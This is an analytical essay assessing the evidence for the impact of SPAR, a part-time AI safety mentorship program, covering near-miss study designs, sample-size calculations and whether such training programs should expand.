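Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them. Kidd argued that its staff might be better at this than outside evaluators because judging a safety program's impact requires a detailed understanding of the research. Coefficient may well have good evidence, but people deciding whether to spend three months on a program, and other programs that want to copy what works, can't use an analysis that only the funder has read.

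Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) estimates that 5 to 10 percent of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The estimate is based partly on the careers of 101 participants, and the evaluators had to judge for themselves what each person would have done without the camp. AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb Research's directors were camp alumni.

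Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programs, wrote that the audit had nudged the organization to publish its own impact assessment. That assessment also had no comparison group, but they said ML4Good would aim to include one for its next cohort.

### Kairos's count of about 80 people

Kairos found about 80 former participants in its programs working full-time at organizations it considers committed to AI safety or policy, a bar it describes as relatively high. An AI agent searched for everyone in the programs' records, and staff then checked each person the agent had found in a full-time role.

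This retrospective found around 80 successes. The auditor wrongly described that figure as the number of people it had looked at, which makes the sample sound small. Kairos does not give the number of people it searched for, but it said in a 2026 job advertisement that it had trained more than 1,000 people in just under two years, which would make the success rate about 8 percent or less.

Many of the 1,000 had finished only recently or were still students. About a year earlier, Kairos had put the total at over 600. Those earlier participants had had longer to find work, and if nearly all of the 80 were among them, their rate would be about 13 percent. Either figure could be too low, because the staff's check removed people the agent had wrongly included but could not add people the agent had missed.

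Kairos does not say how many of the 80 had been in SPAR, so nobody outside the organization can work out a rate for the program. The others came through Kairos's support for university groups and its other programs, and some people had probably taken part in more than one.

Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 careers are mainly due to its programs. It gives three reasons: it reaches people early, many of them had taken part in no other AI safety program, and surveys before and after the programs support the claim. These reasons are stronger for a student who first heard about AI safety from a university group than for a SPAR mentee who had already taken a course and been chosen over several other applicants. Someone who has only taken part in Kairos's programs might have joined a different one if Kairos had turned them down. The surveys can show that people changed their plans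 during a program, but not that they would have kept their old plans without it.

Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants (for SPAR, roughly the top tenth) would take one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. If so, rejected applicants are presumably moving faster too, and alumni's careers would have sped up even if the program had no effect.

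Kairos's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is more confident. Asya Bergal, who works on the team there that funds such programs, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that there are "massive amounts of evidence" that SPAR, support for university groups, and workshops for young people are effective.

The evidence in the post is much better for the other two than for SPAR. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked for the four most important influences on their careers. Of the 329 counted, 25 percent named a university group. SPAR isn't on the published list, but it had only just started, so its absence isn't evidence against the program. Bergal also summarizes the careers of eight people without mentioning SPAR.

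More generally, the survey asked people who were already in the field or on their way into it, so it would miss anyone who attended the same groups and then chose a different career.

### From SPAR to MATS, and back

Many mentees hope that SPAR will help them get into a full-time fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at how people move between programs, using 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships that can lead directly to a job. Clay found 13 direct links between SPAR and MATS, more than between any other two technical programs. AI Safety Camp and MATS had nine, and SPAR and Apart had five. In governance, the GovAI and ERA fellowships also had 13.

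A link means that someone went directly from one program to the other, in either order. Clay does not say how many of the 13 went from SPAR to MATS. Most of them probably did, since 33 of the 218 MATS alumni in the data had done another fellowship before MATS and only 15 had done one after it.

The MATS website has an example of someone moving in each direction between SPAR and MATS. Naci, who works on ways to verify international AI agreements, did research under Aaron Scher at SPAR and under another mentor at MATS. Nina went from MATS to a research job at Anthropic and has since mentored at SPAR.

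Thirteen is almost certainly an undercount, because the data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay notes that fellows are much less likely to list junior programs there than senior ones. A MATS fellow with a strong résumé has little reason to keep listing an unpaid part-time project.

Even a complete count would not give a mentee's chances of getting into MATS, because Clay sampled nine other programs, and SPAR participants appear only if they also took part in one of those. Everyone who did SPAR and then left the field is missing. And if mentors at SPAR and MATS look for the same skills, the same people would get into both even if SPAR taught them nothing.

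Clay also estimated that about 80 percent of the alumni of the nine fellowships still worked in AI safety. Clay made this estimate quickly, partly with AI tools and without formally defining work in AI safety, and describes it as a rough indication. It can't be used as an estimate for SPAR, which is part-time and accepts people at a much earlier stage.

### Does earlier experience help people get into MATS?

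MATS has checked whether applicants with more experience of AI safety did better. Applicants for summer 2026 ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as a structured course or a research program. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares the number of boxes each person ticked with whether any mentor's stream ranked them.

MATS measured the relationship using the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a random applicant ranked by at least one stream ticked more boxes than a random applicant ranked by none, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 would mean that the ranked applicant always ticked more boxes, and guessing would give 0.5.

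Counting boxes gave an AUC of 0.525 for all 2,203 applicants and 0.518 for the 791 finalists in empirical research. Given 100 pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, MATS would have picked the ranked one about 52 or 53 times by this method. A score for how closely applicants' ranking of AI risks matched a reference answer did much better, with an AUC of 0.646 for the whole pool.

SPAR may still help people get into MATS. Someone who had finished SPAR, MARS and AI Safety Camp would presumably tick "research program" once, and so would someone who had dropped out of one of them after a month. Someone who had taken an introductory course but done no research would get the same count. Most people also have one of only a few possible counts, so there are many ties, which pull the AUC toward 0.5.

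MATS asked applicants which programs they had taken part in, but an error in the form spoiled the answers. Applicants who ticked only "research program" were asked about courses, and those who ticked only "structured course" were asked about research programs. Only applicants who ticked both saw both sets of questions. MATS could still compare SPAR alumni with others in that group, though the group may not be typical of all applicants, or it could fix the form and ask the next applicants.

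References are a more promising sign. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6 percent of the applicants who had a reference from someone at an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2 percent of other applicants. Some SPAR mentors work at such organizations, so a mentee who impresses one of them can leave with a reference that most applicants lack. In the 2025 alumni survey, 21 people listed a reference from their mentor among the ways MATS had helped them.

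Again, the difference doesn't show the effect of a reference. People who can get one from an AI safety organization have usually worked with someone there, who may have chosen them because they were already good. Some applicants also dropped out early without submitting references, which makes the group without references look weaker. Still, a mentee choosing between two equally suitable mentors might prefer the one at a safety organization.

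### Comparing people on either side of the line

None of this evidence shows what would have happened to similar people who didn't take part. The auditor suggested looking at applicants who nearly got in.

If a program scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more, evaluators can estimate its effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, which they call a near-miss comparison. People who scored 71 are on average hardly any better than those who scored 69, so the two groups should have had similar careers without the program. If those who scored 71 are much more likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later, the program is probably the reason. With enough applicants, evaluators can also plot outcomes against scores on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump at 70, a method known as regression discontinuity.

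Near the acceptance cutoff, scores predict little about who will do better, since even MATS's applications only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff is much fairer than comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected, because the full accepted group includes all the strongest applicants.

The auditor proposed counting who worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publications as a secondary measure. Evaluators can usually find both online, so they don't need rejected applicants to answer a survey. Evaluators would need a legal basis for using the applications, such as applicants' consent, because people applied to join a program, not to take part in a study. They should also publish their plan before they see any results. Otherwise a program could analyze the results privately and release them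 only if they looked good.

Another commenter, who had worked with ML4Good, objected that such programs are run mainly for their best participants. In a group of 15, they expected the top three to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a near-miss comparison doesn't measure the effect on those three. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had figures to settle the disagreement. SPAR keeps adding places, and each new one goes to someone who only just gets in, so the effect on such people is worth knowing in any case.

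### Why SPAR is a hard case

The auditor wrote that all 17 programs score applicants numerically. Some of SPAR's mentors may do so, but SPAR does not appear to have a common score. Someone who ranked fifth for a popular interpretability project might be a stronger researcher than the first choice for an obscure one. If Kairos ranked all its applicants on one list, no cutoff would separate the accepted applicants from the rejected ones.

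Mentors can disagree strongly about the same applicant. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a MATS fellow's account of applying to nine streams and being rejected by eight. At SPAR, an applicant with the same results would be a mentee on one project and a near miss or worse for the other eight.

All MARS applicants go through the same first stage, a general application, but many who pass it don't get a place. If 40 percent of those just above the cutoff joined MARS and nobody below it did, then raising participants' chances of a safety job by 10 percentage points would raise the average for the group just above the cutoff by only four points. With well under a hundred participants a round, MARS could not detect an effect that small for many years.

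Kairos could instead compare, within each SPAR project, the lowest-ranked applicant the mentor accepted with the highest-ranked one the mentor turned down. It would need each mentor's ranking of applicants, which it may have if it uses ranked lists to match people with projects. The same mentor would have assessed both people in each pair for the same work, so differences in standards between mentors wouldn't affect the comparison.

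Some runners-up will have joined another SPAR project. Kairos should keep them in the comparison, because dropping them would leave a weaker group of runners-up and make SPAR look better than it is. It can then correct for their participation. If everyone in the accepted group took part in SPAR and 20 percent of the runners-up did too, an observed difference of eight points suggests a true effect of about 10 points, since 8 divided by 0.8 is 10.

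Runners-up also go to other programs or try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that streams ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Comparing SPAR participants with narrowly rejected applicants would therefore show how much better SPAR is than whatever people do when it rejects them, which for some will be MARS or a later round of SPAR. That difference is the right one for an applicant to consider, but it could be close to zero even if every one of these programs works well.

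Applying to SPAR can help people even if they are rejected. One rejected applicant wrote a workshop paper that grew out of Santiago Aranguri's test task. That paper would count as a success for the comparison group, even though the work began with an application to SPAR.

### How many people would a study need?

Suppose that 20 percent of runners-up work in AI safety 18 months later, and that SPAR raises this to 30 percent for the people it accepts (both rates are invented). In small groups, a difference of that size could easily be luck. Researchers usually want a program with no effect to have only a 5 percent chance of appearing to have one (the significance level), and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size (the power).

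If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, this gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people in each group.

| Rate without SPAR | Rate with SPAR | People needed in each group |
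|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a study almost four times as large. This is a problem for most of the programs in the audit, some of which take only a dozen or so people at a time. The auditor suggested pooling their data, which would show whether such programs work on average but not which ones work.

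SPAR is large enough to try this comparison alone. One pair from every project that ran in its first three rounds under Kairos would make around 260 pairs, though some projects would have none because the mentor accepted everyone suitable or kept no ranking. Adding Fall 2026 would probably take the total past 290, and an 18-month follow-up of that round would fall in spring 2028. Kairos could get more pairs sooner by taking the last two people accepted and the first two rejected for each project, but the accepted and rejected applicants would be less alike.

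If SPAR's true effect were five points, a study of this size would probably miss it. Kairos should then report the range of effects that fit the data, because readers could easily take "we found no significant effect" to mean that SPAR doesn't work.

A lottery would answer this more reliably. A mentor who couldn't decide between two applicants for the last place could let Kairos choose at random, so that the accepted and rejected groups would differ only by chance. When a commenter proposed randomizing a whole round of MATS, Kidd objected that its mentors are volunteers who want only the best people, that a slightly weaker cohort could do serious harm when there may be only a few years left before very powerful AI arrives, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The first two objections are much weaker if the lottery only breaks ties and mentors can decline to use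 it. The delay is harder to avoid, but a study of past applicants would involve less waiting because some of that time has already passed.

Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database in which organizations can share information about program participants and job applicants who consent. Kairos hopes people will also use it to track programs' effects. To compare mentees with applicants who narrowly missed a place, the database would have to include both groups, and people who left the field might be the most likely to opt out.

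### Would someone else have done the job?

Even a perfect lottery would show only that SPAR helps its own mentees. If a mentee gets a job that someone else would have had, that person may take another safety job from a third candidate, and so on until someone ends up outside the field. If the number of jobs is fixed, SPAR has improved the quality of the people in them without adding a researcher, but if employers hire everyone who meets their standard, it has added one. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how scarce junior researchers are compared with jobs and supervisors for them.

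The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they choose someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Kairos could ask employers who hire SPAR alumni these questions. If a manager says the post would have stayed empty, that is much better evidence that the field gained a researcher than anything the new employee could say, because applicants rarely know who came second.

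A program can help employers even when it doesn't change who gets into the field. A mentor's recommendation can save a manager some interviews and perhaps prevent a bad hire. Evaluators could roughly measure this by asking managers how long they would have spent finding the same person without the program.

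## Should these programs keep growing?

Kairos wants SPAR to grow and has the money to expand it. Kairos favors programs that can expand when public interest does, so that the field can quickly take in many newcomers. SPAR is well suited to this because it is remote and part-time, so it can take a programmer in Lagos who can't leave a job or a mentor who has only two hours a week.

Growth can also make up for mistakes in selection. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately, so programs that selective must turn away many people who would have done well. A cheap program with more places gives some of them another chance.

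SPAR may even be able to grow without accepting weaker mentees. Kairos found that many of the extra applications for Fall 2026 were weaker, but that the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly than the total. SPAR expected to offer about a quarter more places that round. If strong applications rose by half, mentors could have been more selective than before.

### Where the figure of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows comes from

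The first argument against growth is that the field already trains many people. According to Żurek, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. The review doesn't explain the estimate, but it probably comes from *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026), a slightly earlier post announcing a residency run by Kairos and the research center Constellation. The post gives the same range, and Żurek thanks Topaz for feedback.

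A footnote to that post outlines the method, but the post doesn't show the calculation. The number of fellows at 20 programs was projected from public and private information, by extrapolating from real data that ended in late 2024. The programs include SPAR, MARS, AI Safety Camp, FIG and Apart, as well as full-time fellowships such as MATS.

The projection could be too low. SPAR's two rounds in 2026 probably had more than 900 mentees combined, which is 36 to 45 percent of the projected total. Data that ended in late 2024 would not have covered even Kairos's first round, so the projection may have missed much of SPAR's growth.

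But the number of new researchers looking for work is smaller than 2,000. Someone who did SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn would presumably count as two fellows. A SPAR mentee may have done 65 hours of research, compared with 480 for a MATS fellow, and may have two years of a degree left. Żurek gives the 2,000 figure in a section on technical research, but the 20 programs include several on policy. Adding Żurek's separate guess of several hundred policy fellows would therefore count some people twice.

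Even half of 2,000 would be a lot for a field that, by Topaz and colleagues' count, employs a few thousand researchers.

### Who would supervise them all?

Żurek concludes that the field has plenty of ways to train young researchers but too few senior ones to guide them. Research managers and experienced heads of operations are especially hard to find. Organizations looking for senior operations staff mostly have to choose between juniors who care about AI safety and experienced people who don't. Żurek would still welcome new research training programs if they aim at more senior people or fill particular gaps.

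Żurek had been in AI safety for only four months and warns that the review relies heavily on MATS and its co-lead, Ryan Kidd. One of the review's main sources is a report by John Teichman for MATS Research, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Teichman found that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organizations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision, even when they have money for more staff.

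If that is right, another hundred beginners won't help much unless some of them learn to work independently. SPAR may also make the shortage worse if senior researchers supervise mentees instead of junior colleagues. This is probably less of a problem for SPAR than for a full-time fellowship, because many of its mentors are doctoral students or recent fellows. MATS accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants for its Winter 2026 program, and some of the rest may be good enough to help a beginner.

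Kairos itself has doubts about training more researchers. Topaz and colleagues, whose argument Kairos later cited as its own, think each additional researcher now adds less to the field, particularly outside the top tenth. They report that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs for program managers and other generalists may attract zero to five.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with expanding SPAR. Kairos believes that a few people account for most of the impact, and a large program may be the cheapest way to find them. But the case for growth then depends on how many of the extra mentees are exceptional, and Kairos hasn't published that number.

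### Kidd and habryka on growth and quality

The most detailed public argument about growth took place in November 2025 under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At MATS, applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years. Growing tenfold would require a rate of 1.33-fold a year, and a hundredfold would require 1.78-fold.

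Kidd did not think growth had to lower standards, because grantmakers and selective programs such as MATS could still turn away any weaker people the introductory programs let in. Even if the average researcher became weaker, Kidd expected the field to achieve more overall.

The main critic was habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. habryka agreed that more people should start organizations but didn't believe the field could simply filter out weaker people later. In habryka's view, people who have spent months preparing for a career in AI safety feel entitled to a place in it. When they are turned away, they learn to look like the people who get in, and some may press for lower standards. Grantmakers and employers then find it harder to recognize good work, which hurts strong candidates too. habryka compared this to the pressure on elite universities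 to relax admissions and inflate grades.

Hiring managers have noticed something similar. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. It describes résumés that match the job description too closely to seem genuine. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. But language models make such résumés easy to write in any field, so training programs may have little to do with the problem.

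Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar every round and felt little pressure from rejected applicants. habryka thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several rounds, and that half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this and said measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. habryka suspected that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted programming and machine learning skills and cared less about strategy. Kidd agreed that many mentors had these priorities but considered this a strength.

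Neither had published figures that could settle the question. MATS later found that average ratings were nearly flat over four rounds, which supports neither a steady rise nor a steep fall. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had dropped slightly. In their view, the fourth round had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. They also thought most fellows in the eighth round were very concerned about the risk to humanity.

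Kidd then brought up SPAR, which had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd said SPAR could take more people because it was remote, part-time and unpaid, and offered to bet that its participants had a significantly lower average research impact than MATS participants. Kidd also said many confounders could affect the comparison and suggested following participants from several programs over time. habryka didn't dispute the bet and had never claimed that selection at MATS was useless.

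### When a lower average is worth having

With three times as many participants as MATS, SPAR would match MATS's total impact if the average SPAR participant had a third as much impact as the average MATS fellow. SPAR could also have more impact per dollar. If a MATS fellow costs $40,000 and a SPAR mentee costs $2,000, the mentee needs only 5 percent of the fellow's impact to be equally good value. Both figures are invented, though a 12-week MATS stipend alone is about $19,000.

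SPAR's low cost is less of an advantage if the field is short of mentors' time. A mentor who gives 65 hours to three mentees spends about 22 hours on each. If a MATS mentor spends 40 hours on a fellow, the SPAR mentee needs 55 percent of the fellow's impact for both programs to have the same impact per hour of mentoring. The comparison is fairest when the same person could have mentored in either program, since a doctoral student whom MATS would have rejected as a mentor can work with SPAR without reducing the mentoring time available to MATS.

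Whether a program should grow depends more on the impact of the mentees it would add than on the average across all mentees. If 300 mentees had an average impact of 10 points and SPAR added 200 more who averaged 4, the overall average would drop to 7.6, but the total would rise from 3,000 to 3,800, so growth would have helped.

That calculation assumes that the new mentees don't affect the first 300. If growth makes it harder for employers to tell a good SPAR project from a poor one, and the first 300 each lose three points as a result, the total loss is 900 points and growth has done harm. This is where Kidd and habryka disagree. Kidd expects later filters to prevent most of the loss, while habryka expects the extra people to make the filters worse.

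The speed of growth also matters. A reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* mentioned Eternal September, the name early internet users gave to the period after 1993, when newcomers arrived faster than existing users could teach them the customs of online forums. SPAR has the same problem if many of its mentors learned the field only a year or two before their mentees.

Newcomers could also make things worse by taking jobs that make AI more powerful. Another participant in the discussion had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. This person's clearest effect was on an attendee who had decided to work on AI safety but a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimated that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni do such work at the leading companies. SPAR doesn't appear to have published a figure for its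 own alumni, who are more numerous and harder to track.

Under Kairos's funding announcement, one reader argued that training a capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because so few people work on safety. In a field with 9,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 100 of each increases the first group by about 1 percent and the second by 10 percent. Another reader objected that companies may need some safety work before they can release better models, in which case training more safety researchers would speed up those releases. Whether a program has made AI safer therefore depends on what its safety researchers work on and for whom, as well as on how many it has trained.

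### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do some of the work that mentors give to beginners. In Teichman's interviews for MATS Research, some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were starting to let agents build whole features by themselves. A mentor who writes a proposal in November for research that ends in May should assume agents will have improved by then.

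The people Teichman interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they could see when the tools' code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later.

At the time of the interviews, organizations still most wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments on an established line of research. But most of the technical organizations expected "Connectors", who come up with new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Kidd likewise expected AI to replace or supplement Iterators, and thought "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects, were increasingly in demand.

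This is awkward for SPAR, which gives mentees a ready-made question and has them carry out the work. Mentors could instead let agents write the first version of an experiment and ask mentees to find its flaws. They could also have each mentee propose the next experiment and defend it before anyone runs it. Mentees would get less practice at programming and more at judging results, but they need some programming experience to judge code.

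AI agents also make it easier for mentors to do without mentees. If an agent can run an experiment in an afternoon, three beginners who need several hours of help a week are a poor source of labor. There may be fewer mentors as a result, and those who remain will increasingly be people who want to train others. Policy projects that depend on talking to officials or building trust with companies, however, are much harder to hand over to an agent.

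### Four ways to expand

Kairos could accept more mentees, support mentors better, run longer projects for fewer people, or leave SPAR at its present size and let funders pay for more places in full-time fellowships.

Adding mentees would be the easiest way to grow, since thousands of people already apply. But SPAR would also need more mentors, who would probably be less experienced than the current ones. A larger SPAR would give more people a first project but do little about the lack of supervision they face afterwards.

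Better support for mentors would help with that shortage, because a doctoral student who learns to run a SPAR team well may be able to supervise junior staff a few years later. Four research managers at $160,000 each would cost $640,000 a year in salaries, less than 3 percent of Kairos's new annual funding. In a round with 137 projects, each manager would support about 34 projects. The same money would cover 12-week stipends for about 33 full-time MATS fellows, excluding housing and travel.

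Research managers could also get mentees better references. Teichman found that employers put the most weight on having worked with someone or on an endorsement from a researcher they trust, and suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each person's judgment, speed, communication and independence. Evaluating 500 mentees at fifteen minutes each would take mentors 125 hours in total. Employers would learn less from a mentor they had never heard of, but a research manager who had seen 30 teams could help them compare mentees.

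Some employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess four or five times as many people. SPAR can partly meet both needs by starting with many short projects and extending the best. If mentors average five hours a week, 137 projects take about 8,900 mentor hours over 13 weeks. Extending 30 of them for another three months would add about 22 percent. Doubling the length of every project would require either halving the number of projects or finding twice as many mentor hours.

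More places at the next stage would help mentees who are ready for full-time research, and AI companies have begun to offer them. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellows program since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from it. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. These programs can use the companies' own researchers as mentors, whom SPAR would struggle to recruit in large numbers. But fellows then need jobs, and if employers can't supervise more junior staff, extra fellowships mostly mean that people wait for a job instead of a fellowship.

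Better support for mentors looks like the best of the four ways to spend the next few hundred thousand dollars. It would help SPAR's current mentees and show whether less experienced mentors can do well with support, which Kairos needs to know before it recruits many more of them.

It might also give experienced professionals a way into the field. The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked for 15 years on average, and one went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers received hundreds of applications for a single post and still left posts unfilled for months. Żurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Kairos could ask a former engineering manager to look after five SPAR teams part-time for one round, then ask the five mentors whether it helped.
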